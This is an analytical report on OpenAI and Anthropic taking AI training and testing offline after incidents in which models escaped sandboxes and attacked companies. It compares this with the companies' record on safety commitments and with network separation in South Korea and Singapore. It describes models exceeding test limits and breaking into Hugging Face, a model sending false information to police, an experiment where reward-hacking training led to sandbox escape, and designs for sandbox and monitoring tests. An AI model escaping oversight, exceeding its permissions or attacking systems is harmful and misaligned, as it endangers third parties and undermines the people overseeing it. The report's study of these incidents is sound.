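TecnoAndroid notes that browsing online helps considerably in developing agents' abilities, so a developer that gives it up may sell worse agents. OpenAI replies that models can learn the same skills on its offline web.

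Anthropic taught Claude to operate a computer offline in 2024, which gives that reply some support. The products since September are also mildly encouraging. OpenAI says it has made Dots faster and more reliable since their launch, a period in which its frontier training had no live access. But this claim is advertising, and the improvement may have come from models OpenAI trained earlier or from better software around them. No company has published a proper comparison, which would train two versions of a model, one on the live web and one on copies of websites, and test both on real websites.

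Connected products also reduce the loss. A developer whose agents visit real websites for millions of customers can learn from complaints and failed tasks which kinds of page cause trouble, then build imitations for training. It might learn much less if the restriction also applied to customers.

### Whether tests should be connected

The strongest reason to keep a test online is to learn what the model does online. In the summer, for example, the British institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions. An offline test might have produced similar behaviour against imitation targets, but the testers would have had to guess whether the model would do the same to real ones.

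Developers generally test a model's web searching on the live internet and publish the score so that buyers can compare products. Anthropic has dropped some of these tests and moved others offline, but its rivals can still report live scores. A score from stored pages isn't strictly comparable with one from the live web, because the answers may be easier or harder to find. If buyers care about the comparison, Anthropic's sales staff have a reason to want the cut-off lifted, even though the cut-off doesn't affect any product.

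Cutting a test off from the internet can also make a model behave worse. Agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task has no solution, and Anthropic warns its testers that this makes the agents more likely to exceed the test's limits. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had been told that they had no internet access, although they did. Anthropic thinks the models may have kept believing that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

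It recommends designing offline tests more carefully. Before the tests begin, testers should confirm that every task is solvable and let the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have a hole.

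Anthropic still allows exceptions for outside testers who need a connection. It decides each case by whether it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. This seems a sensible compromise, since a total ban would have prevented some of the most informative tests. But the benefits go to the developer and the testers, and the owner of a website that the model attacks has no say in whether the test takes place.

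Disconnecting a model from the internet limits the damage it can do but doesn't change its inclinations. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward cheating or can't be solved honestly, contributed to its incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat, then ran it in simulations of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

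The experiment supports the scientists who think the fault lies partly in the models, though it doesn't prove that cheating caused the real incidents. It also suggests that better training could in principle make the restriction unnecessary, which would be a reason to reconnect some day. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10% of them, so this work is slow and expensive too.

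### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Neither company's cut-off binds other developers. Engadget lists Google among the companies whose models have misbehaved, but it is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese companies have taken frontier training or testing offline. Several reports on OpenAI's policy, including those from InfoCom and The Vanguard USA, name only Anthropic as having done this earlier. That is weak evidence that the others had not, because a company can change its training without announcing it.

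A company that has disclosed no break-in also has less reason to announce a fix. OpenAI and Anthropic were explaining themselves to angry victims, governments and, in Anthropic's case, future shareholders. A rival that quietly disconnected its training clusters would get little credit and might draw attention to problems it had not disclosed.

Other companies have safeguards that leave models connected. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI published its guidelines, Nvidia offered open-source tools for keeping agents inside their sandboxes, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI presented its guidelines as current best practice and invited comments, so any developer can adopt or ignore them. If China's Moonshot AI introduced an offline rule, it would not affect the models the company has already published for anyone to run.

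So far, the restriction covers two of the strongest competitors and perhaps nobody else. That may be enough for it to hold while training offline puts them at little disadvantage. If a rival showed that live training produced clearly better agents, the two companies would have to choose between keeping the policy and protecting their position in the market.

### The position in early December

OpenAI had not loosened its policy by 18 November, when it repeated that training without live access was the responsible approach. By then its offline rule had lasted at least 59 days, counting from the September breach. That is longer than the 18 days Codex went without an internet option, but much shorter than the 22 months OpenAI kept ChatGPT's browser from submitting forms. Fifty-nine days is too short to show whether the rule would survive a serious competitive threat.

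OpenAI has made ending the cut-off depend on progress in alignment, better monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. The company controls only some of this. If it means that the rest of the world must repair its software first, the cut-off could last for years. But OpenAI has set no measure for any of the three, and it can decide for itself when they have improved enough.

The most likely route to reconnection is through safety cases, OpenAI's term for written arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI uses them to decide whether frontier training can proceed and has made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the evidence. It concedes that these cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but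 both bodies belong to the organisation that wants the models trained.

Anthropic's condition is narrower and easier to meet. The cut-off lasts until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like the October cases. Its new blocking tools had already stopped all of those cases in a test when it announced the rule, so the condition was arguably almost met on the first day. A stricter test would use cases that the tools' designers had never seen. That matters because Anthropic's first search missed an entire incident and the police tip went unnoticed for 72 days.

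It is less certain that Anthropic's cut-off was still complete in early December. The company can end it without anyone else's agreement, and customers would see no immediate difference in Claude.

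## How AI companies have kept their other security promises

OpenAI and Anthropic can reconnect their models whenever they choose. How AI companies have treated earlier promises that nobody could force them to keep is probably the best guide to how long the two will wait. AI companies have mostly kept the safeguards they were already running but have often rewritten promises about safeguards they would need later.

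### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find faults, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect.

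The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out, using only what 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with the whole team.

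OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored four, and the average score was 53%. Every company had published something about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared information with the government.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. The three questions were whether a company described its protections for the weights, had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and restricted access. Together the 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points. Eleven got none, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider threats.

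A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. The companies had never promised to publish details of their security, and they have good reason not to, since those details could help attackers. Some signatories also had few weights to guard because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they hardly develop models. But more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public still could not tell whether they had kept their promises.

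Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify them. The 2026 cut-offs largely meet the first two criteria, since each company named the activities it was taking offline. But the public can't easily verify them, just as it can't easily verify weight security, because the evidence is inside the company's network. Under the study's method, OpenAI could probably earn full marks for its offline rule by describing it in enough detail, whether or not the barrier worked.

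### Anthropic narrows its security standard

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar policy. In it, the company promised that if a model gained a particular dangerous capability, it would put certain safeguards in place before going further. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It includes measures against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

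Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made its teams rush. The reason was sensible, but the company had still changed the rule to fit what it was already doing. Outsiders would probably never have heard about the missed deadline if Anthropic hadn't reported it.

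Anthropic made a more serious change on 14 May 2025. In its March 2025 policy, it had promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, meaning roughly employees working for a foreign intelligence service. In the May version, Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk", and defined a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. The standard no longer covered anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time, because they now counted as sophisticated insiders.

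Under the new wording, the ASL-3 standard does not require Anthropic to be able to stop an engineer from copying the weights if that engineer can request time on a machine that runs the model, for example two hours to fix a fault. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees can request such access.

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) calls the new wording "a minor revision" and gives its reasons. It says the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from many people using a model without its safeguards. It thinks they would be more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model. In automated AI research, it worries more about a model sabotaging work from inside the company than about theft.

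This is a reasonable account of which risk is larger, but it omits that one employee could put the stolen files online, which would give many people the model without its safeguards. Although the standard did not cover these employees, Anthropic had earlier published plans to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve.

The timing makes the change look worse, because eight days later Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The stricter wording had little effect on the company while no model needed the standard, and Anthropic dropped it just before it would have had to comply.

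### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The May 2025 version was more specific. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security it could not yet provide, and a new model in training turned out to be as capable, the company promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

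Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version lists measures the company will take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with an extremely capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing", according to wording it added in April after readers asked for clarification.

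Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found its thresholds hard to apply, because a model could come close to one without clearly crossing it. Governments had moved slowly, so the company could not expect help from regulation. And it might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a RAND assessment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

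Competition underlies all of this. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nearly the same argument would apply to a company that kept its models offline while rivals trained theirs on the live web.

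Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that even the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. By May 2025 Anthropic had widened this escape clause to cover any rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it promised to be open about the overall risk and to press the American government to act.

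Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Keeping the pledge and then using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The old rules also discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have serious consequences. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do.

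They also see a loss to the public, because a pause by a leading company would have shown governments that it took the danger seriously. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, but a report justifying continued work despite an unacceptable risk would not have the same effect. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, assesses its own progress and must accept outside review only in narrow circumstances.

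The rewrite also weakened future security. Anthropic had planned to protect against theft by state hackers at its next safety level, but the new policy made this a recommendation to the industry instead. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing. They guess that the company no longer expected cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe. By then, one of its models had already carried out the January break-in, which Anthropic discovered months later.

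One Anthropic promise could favour isolation. The company commits to "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt than it cost the rival. If OpenAI's offline training proved effective and cheap, Anthropic would have some duty to do the same. But the clause does not require Anthropic to delay any model in the meantime, and it does not help if isolation is expensive, which is when a company would most need a push to adopt it.

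### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. The required safeguards did not depend on what other companies did.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI made its safety requirements depend partly on its competitors' safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Critics singled out this sentence at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

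The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more careful than the sentence. It explains that a rival's reckless release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do little to reduce it. For example, if a rival has already given everyone a model that can help to build a weapon, locking up a similar model achieves less. Before using the clause to loosen its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has made such a release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

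These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, since Anthropic set no minimum for its safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could cut its own a long way and still be more protective. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about the break-ins in August 2026, when it was adding safeguards. The clause matters more as a sign of how the company reasons about competitors, because its offline rule came in a separate policy, which it could change without invoking the clause.

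### Whether OpenAI passed its own red line

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

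In July 2026, after two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, several safety advocates argued that the company had reached that point. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the text supported this. He pointed out that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

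Johnson also saw a possible defense for OpenAI. The phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That defense does not apply to the other definition, which does not mention severity. Under that definition, the question is whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the method was new, and the framework does not define either term.

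OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, was High and not Critical. It could not then rule out Critical abilities in Astra, but that model had not taken part in the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical and called it the first model to reach that level, which implies that neither model in the break-in had.

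So OpenAI's position is that a model that escaped a locked-down environment through an unknown flaw and then stole from another company fell short of OpenAI's highest danger level. That may be right, since attacking one company is less than attacking "many" critical systems, and OpenAI has seen test results that its critics have not. But a red line is of limited use to the public if outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed it.

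The same groups had a similar dispute in February, after OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking. Critics claimed OpenAI had skipped the required safeguards against a model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnson argued in July that the Hugging Face models plainly had this ability and asked where the safeguards were.

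OpenAI did not keep to its own plan for Critical models either. In its 2025 framework, it expected to update the document again before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it apparently rated Astra under the old version.

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" turned out to be narrower than those words suggest. It promised to stop only until it had "specified" safeguards, so writing down an adequate standard could be enough to end the halt. OpenAI also required safeguards during development, and when it paused Astra in August, it allowed some work on the model to continue. A company could defend that as following the framework.

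### Anthropic withholds a model and then sells it

Refusing to sell a product is a closer test of commercial pressure than writing a policy document, because the company gives up revenue every day. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding flaws in software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released one to the public as Claude Fable 5.

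Anthropic's explanation was that it now had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company was confident new guardrails would keep people from misusing the model's hacking skills. Fable passed requests about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model and told the customer. Anthropic accepted that it would block some harmless requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

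Anthropic identified a danger, built a defence against it and then ended the restriction, which is how an exit condition should work. The case is less reassuring because Anthropic had not published a test that the guardrails had to pass, and it alone decided that they were good enough. It also released the model just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. Goldman reports this sequence without claiming a connection, and Anthropic might well have wanted to release its best model in June anyway.

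The guardrails also dealt with only part of the danger, because they were meant to stop people from using the model to attack others. The break-ins Anthropic discovered that summer involved models acting in ways nobody had asked for, which a filter on customers' questions would not necessarily catch. A company that lifts a restriction because it has solved the original problem can easily overlook a second problem the restriction was also containing.

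Customers soon forced Anthropic to change another of Fable's limits. Deep in a 319-page document, the company had disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development, without telling them. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said the limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling", and researchers who usually side with Anthropic on safety also objected. Within about a day, the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

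Anthropic kept the limit and gave up only the secrecy, which was hard to defend. But it changed a safety measure within a day of users getting angry, while it took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent false information to the police. Paying customers complain about a restriction immediately, whereas evidence that the restriction is needed may come much later, from people who don't pay the company.

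It took a government to remove Fable from the market, through the Commerce Department's order that same month.

### The companies' reply

Anthropic has always called its policy a "living document" and argues that a fixed rule would soon become a bad one. When it wrote the first version, language models were mostly chat programs, and they now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Anthropic also learned that some of its thresholds did not work. Its models pass nearly every quick test of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

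OpenAI makes a similar case. Most of its framework dates from 2023, when no model could do what Astra can. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at the company, said its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Companies can reasonably revise rules they wrote in 2023, but new evidence should sometimes make a rule stricter and sometimes looser. OpenAI and Anthropic both became stricter after the break-ins, when the evidence was public and embarrassing. Their earlier changes mostly gave them more freedom, and several came shortly before a rule would have begun to restrict them. OpenAI added its clause about rivals two months before it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after reporting that it was increasingly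 difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company, under the old policy, to make a formal case that it had reduced the resulting risks, a requirement the new policy doesn't include. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since a company learns most about a rule's faults when it is about to apply it.

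The companies have also kept some of their promises. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force when it dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's policy had pushed it to build the filters that now block dangerous requests, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. This is mildly encouraging for the offline rules, which are also already in force. A company that has rebuilt its network and trained its staff to work within it has already done much of the work of following those rules, whereas the promise to pause some day had not yet required any.

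OpenAI's best answer to its critics is that it stopped training in the summer of 2026 without a regulator's order. California's maximum fine for breaking a published framework is tiny compared with the cost of a two-week pause. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical, even though that rating brought extra safeguards and a slower release. This is evidence against the worry that companies will always avoid declaring that they have crossed a threshold.

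OpenAI paused some of its work just after its models had attacked another company, while reporters and governments were watching, so the episode does not show what it would do without a recent attack or outside scrutiny. The company chose which work to stop and when to resume it. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. By late September, customers' agents were running on Astra.

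## South Korea and Singapore: office computers cut off from the internet

OpenAI and Anthropic took their models offline voluntarily, but South Korea and Singapore imposed a similar restriction on office workers. In 2013 South Korea ordered its financial firms to keep their internal networks off the internet. The rule still applies, but it has so many exceptions that the regulator plans to replace it. Singapore's government announced in 2016 that it would take civil servants' work computers offline, and in 2020 it let most of them back on.

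Both governments were trying to keep attackers out, whereas the scientists who signed the October 2026 letter worry about AI models getting out. The drawback is much the same, because anyone or anything behind the barrier loses access to something useful.

### South Korea's rule of 2013

On 20 March 2013 malware wiped the disks of tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and some banks' cash machines stopped working. The government blamed North Korea. The attackers had taken over servers that companies used to send software updates to their own staff, so a single break-in could reach a whole office. Since September 2013 the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the financial regulator, has required financial firms to keep their networks separate from the internet, according to The Korea Times (2024).

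One clause of the rule covers office machines such as staff laptops, as the law firm Kim & Chang explains in *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용*. In offices, firms could separate the networks by software. A stricter clause covers the systems in a firm's data centre and any terminal connected directly to them, such as the computer an engineer uses to repair the software that records customers' balances. Data centres needed physical separation, with different machines and cables.

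Many firms gave each employee two computers, while others gave them one and provided internet access through a virtual machine. Employees had to pass spreadsheets from outside through a transfer system that scanned and logged each file. Programmers could not download code libraries directly to the internal network, and when AI assistants arrived, staff could not use them there either.

The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects firms for the FSC, has a department for computer systems. Physical separation makes the department's inspections fairly easy, since an inspector can compare the network plan with the cables and check whether a computer loads a web page. A bank also needs its regulator's goodwill for so many other things that a secret connection would not be worth the risk.

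Firms paid for the duplicate equipment, but South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) has emphasised less visible problems. It blamed the separation of office computers from the internet for "work inefficiency" and for failures to develop new products, though it did not quantify either.

### What separation protected

No attack since 2013 has paralysed several South Korean banks at once in the same way. That is weak evidence that the rule works, because such attacks are rare and firms improved their other defences over the same years. Data thefts continued. In January 2014 prosecutors revealed that a contractor had copied the records of about 100 million card accounts onto a USB stick, which separating the networks would not have stopped. In 2025 hackers took data on nearly three million Lotte Card customers from an online payment server, which has to be connected to the internet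 to work.

A wave of attacks in autumn 2026 is more informative. Between 30 September and 3 November, 37 firms reported 40 breaches that exposed about 473,000 records, according to Kim Yang-sub's *"AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동*. The attackers mostly got in through peripheral systems. Seo Yu-mi (2026), in *해커는 쓰고 금융사는 못 쓰는 최신 AI… ‘망분리’ 빗장 푼다*, noted that the weaknesses were in systems such as a simple lookup service for loan brokers and a mobile system for bank staff, rather than in the core transaction systems. The stolen records included names, identity numbers and account numbers, but by early November the FSC had found no leaked account passwords and no losses from individual customers' accounts. Thieves did take about 1bn won (roughly $700,000), mainly from pooled accounts at small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders.

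Hwang Seok-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, told the news agency Newspim that separation had helped limit the damage and was a minimum safeguard. Supporters of loosening the rule reply that it didn't keep the attackers out and makes it harder for firms to use AI against them. These positions are compatible, because separation seems to protect the systems it covers, but those systems are a shrinking share of a bank's business. Banks now also operate through apps, outside brokers and partner companies, which need connections.

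### Exceptions from 2020 to 2026

The first large exceptions, which had little to do with chatbots, began in 2020, when the regulators let staff working from home during Covid connect to internal networks from outside. In August 2022 the FSC planned exceptions for development and test servers, partly to help firms build AI, according to Asia Economy's *Financial Services Commission Allows Reuse of Pseudonymized Financial Data*. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FSC approved a broader easing of the rules on separation and cloud computing, as Song reported in *Financial Services Commission to Ease Cloud and Network Separation Regulations*.

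Generative AI became a main argument for easing network separation in August 2024. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) described separation as a source of inefficiency and an obstacle to research. The FSC's chairman at the time, Kim Byoung-hwan, said the rules had been "isolating Korea from the rest of the world", according to *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*. The FSC let firms apply to connect generative AI to their internal networks through its regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules for approved projects. Each firm first had to prepare security measures, which officials would inspect. In the longer run, the FSC wanted to stop listing forbidden practices and make firms responsible for their own security, with strict penalties when they failed.

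The roadmap also covered cloud software, which runs on the supplier's computers and reaches the customer over the internet. By 2026 suppliers delivered most commercial software and AI tools this way, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *금융회사 SaaS 이용 관련 망분리 규제 개선의 주요 내용과 시사점* (2026). A firm that strictly followed the 2013 rule therefore had to do without more of these products each year, although nobody had changed the rule.

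Since 20 April 2026 financial firms have been able to use cloud software for office work without applying to the sandbox, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). The exemption doesn't cover handling customers' identity or credit information. The Financial Security Institute, the industry's security body, screens each program before a firm uses it. The firm must then evaluate its own compliance every six months and report the result to its chief security officer, so much of the checking after the initial screening happens inside the firm.

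The same month, Anthropic's Mythos model set off what South Korean officials and reporters call the "Mythos shock", because it could find software flaws and plan how to break in. An official at the Financial Services Commission (FSC) told Seo that AI can't detect an intrusion unless a firm connects it to records such as access logs, which the separation rule made difficult. On 22 May the FSC met security chiefs and discussed letting firms use outside AI for defence. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) offered the waiver to 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won (about $7bn) in assets and 1,000 regular staff. It would last one year and take the form of a no-action letter, in which a regulator promises not to punish a specified breach.

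The Financial Supervisory Service's letter lists GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of the permitted AI services and limits them to security analysis and threat detection. The regulator let banks connect to frontier models in response to the alarm those models had caused.

The FSC chose ten firms for the trial in June. Their AI tools examined internal source code and found many flaws, including weak access controls and places where an attacker could insert commands. The FSC considered the method fairly effective against the main causes of the recent breaches. But the trial doesn't prove that banks needed an outside connection for this work. They could have run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, though it would probably have been somewhat less capable than the best closed models.

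Demand was also weaker than the regulator's urgency suggests. Only 20 of the 49 eligible firms applied, according to the lawmaker Park Min-kyu, quoted in *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (Do Su-hwa, 2026). Park blamed the waiver's one-year term, which had no provision for renewal. A firm would have to pay a considerable sum for a system it might soon have to switch off. If he is right, a temporary exception creates pressure to make it permanent, because firms won't invest otherwise.

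### The breaches delay the loosening by a month

In September the Financial Services Commission (FSC) lowered the size limits and added payment firms, which raised the number of eligible companies to 75. It offered 15 places in a second round, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). The breaches then began, and on 4 October the current chairman, Lee Eog-weon, told an emergency meeting that firms must use AI to defend against AI. Three days later the FSC postponed the second round.

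It resumed on 6 November and named 13 firms. The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) pointed out that they did not include KB Kookmin Bank, which had just lost the personal information of 2,091 customers. Shinhan Bank and Hana Bank had also suffered breaches, but the FSC had already chosen them for the first round.

The FSC did tighten other rules. It ordered that every outside connection at about 580 firms be inspected by the end of the year. A firm that finds a serious flaw must shut down the affected service. It can reopen the service without fixing the flaw only if the service is important, substitute controls are in place and the chief executive approves. Large firms will have to assess their weaknesses twice a year instead of once. Lee also warned that chief executives would answer for serious negligence.

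The FSC announced these measures on 5 November, together with a task force to replace separation. The task force has until the end of March 2027 to set out how a firm can qualify to leave the rule and what controls it must have instead. The waiver for defensive AI will become permanent. On 1 December the FSC announced a further plan to widen the exceptions and release firms with strong security from the rule, as Do Su-hwa reported in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (2026). The breaches held up the barrier's removal for about a month, though they had looked like a reason to keep it.

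Most firms remain under the rule for now, and small ones will probably stay under it longest. Park says savings banks have about six security staff on average, so most could not run the monitoring that the FSC wants in place of separation. Separation may be the best defence they can manage.

South Korea has also relaxed the separation of government networks. Under National Intelligence Service rules, ministries had kept their office systems apart from the internet since the late 2000s. In September 2024, a month after the FSC's roadmap, the intelligence service announced that it would grade government systems as classified, sensitive or open, and it published guidelines in 2025. Classified systems stay isolated, while agencies can connect less sensitive ones to cloud and AI services with controls that suit the grade. Officials can therefore tell in advance what may go online, without having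 to ask about each project as banks did under the sandbox. The FSC's task force, which includes the intelligence service, is also considering protections that depend on how important the data is.

### Singapore takes its civil servants offline

In June 2016 The Straits Times reported, citing a leaked document, that Singapore would cut about 100,000 government computers off the internet by May 2017. The plan covered every ministry, agency and statutory board (a public body with its own legal powers), according to Fortune (2016). The government confirmed the plan but said officials could ask for a second device for browsing, as GovInsider reported in *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*. The second device could not reach work email or citizens' data.

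The government wanted to stop hackers from stealing that data. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, asked how the government would explain it if people's identity numbers and tax returns were found for sale online. He had used separate computers since the start of the year and called this "inconvenient" but "doable", according to *PM Lee Hsien Loong* (2016).

The rule was harder on people with less equipment. In Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*, a civil servant described sharing two internet terminals among 20 people and making several trips a day to download files. The magazine changed the names of everyone it interviewed because they were afraid to complain openly. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's technology, acknowledges in *Secure Internet Surfing* that the rule "impeded productivity". But a ministry doesn't lose citizens to a rival with better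 internet access. The pressure to end the rule came from inside the government, which had imposed it, so the government could take its time.

### The SingHealth breach

The 2016 rule did not cover public hospitals. In 2018 attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a large group of public hospitals and clinics, and repeatedly searched for the prime minister's records. Teo Chee Hean, a deputy prime minister, said that SingHealth's internet-connected front-line computers had given the intruders thousands of possible ways in. He said the government "could and should" have separated them from the internet as it had its own computers, according to The Online Citizen's *SingHealth fiasco* (2018).

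A committee of inquiry found that the theft had more than one cause and "was not inevitable", according to the responsible minister's summary to parliament, MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). Staff at IHiS, the company that ran the hospitals' computer systems, lacked training, and some of those in charge of responding did too little even when the signs were clear. The network had weaknesses that IHiS could have fixed beforehand. SingHealth's managers had no view of the risks and depended entirely on IHiS. The government accepted all 16 of the committee's recommendations, and the data protection regulator fined the two organisations S$1m in total.

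Better practice might therefore have stopped the attack with the computers still online. The events of July 2018 also give some support to Teo's view. After the first attempts to shut the attackers out, malicious activity reappeared on 19 July. Officials cut SingHealth off from ordinary web browsing the next day and saw nothing suspicious afterwards. But IHiS had also blocked the attackers' servers, disabled the tool they used and reinstalled machines, so nobody can say how much of the effect was due to separation.

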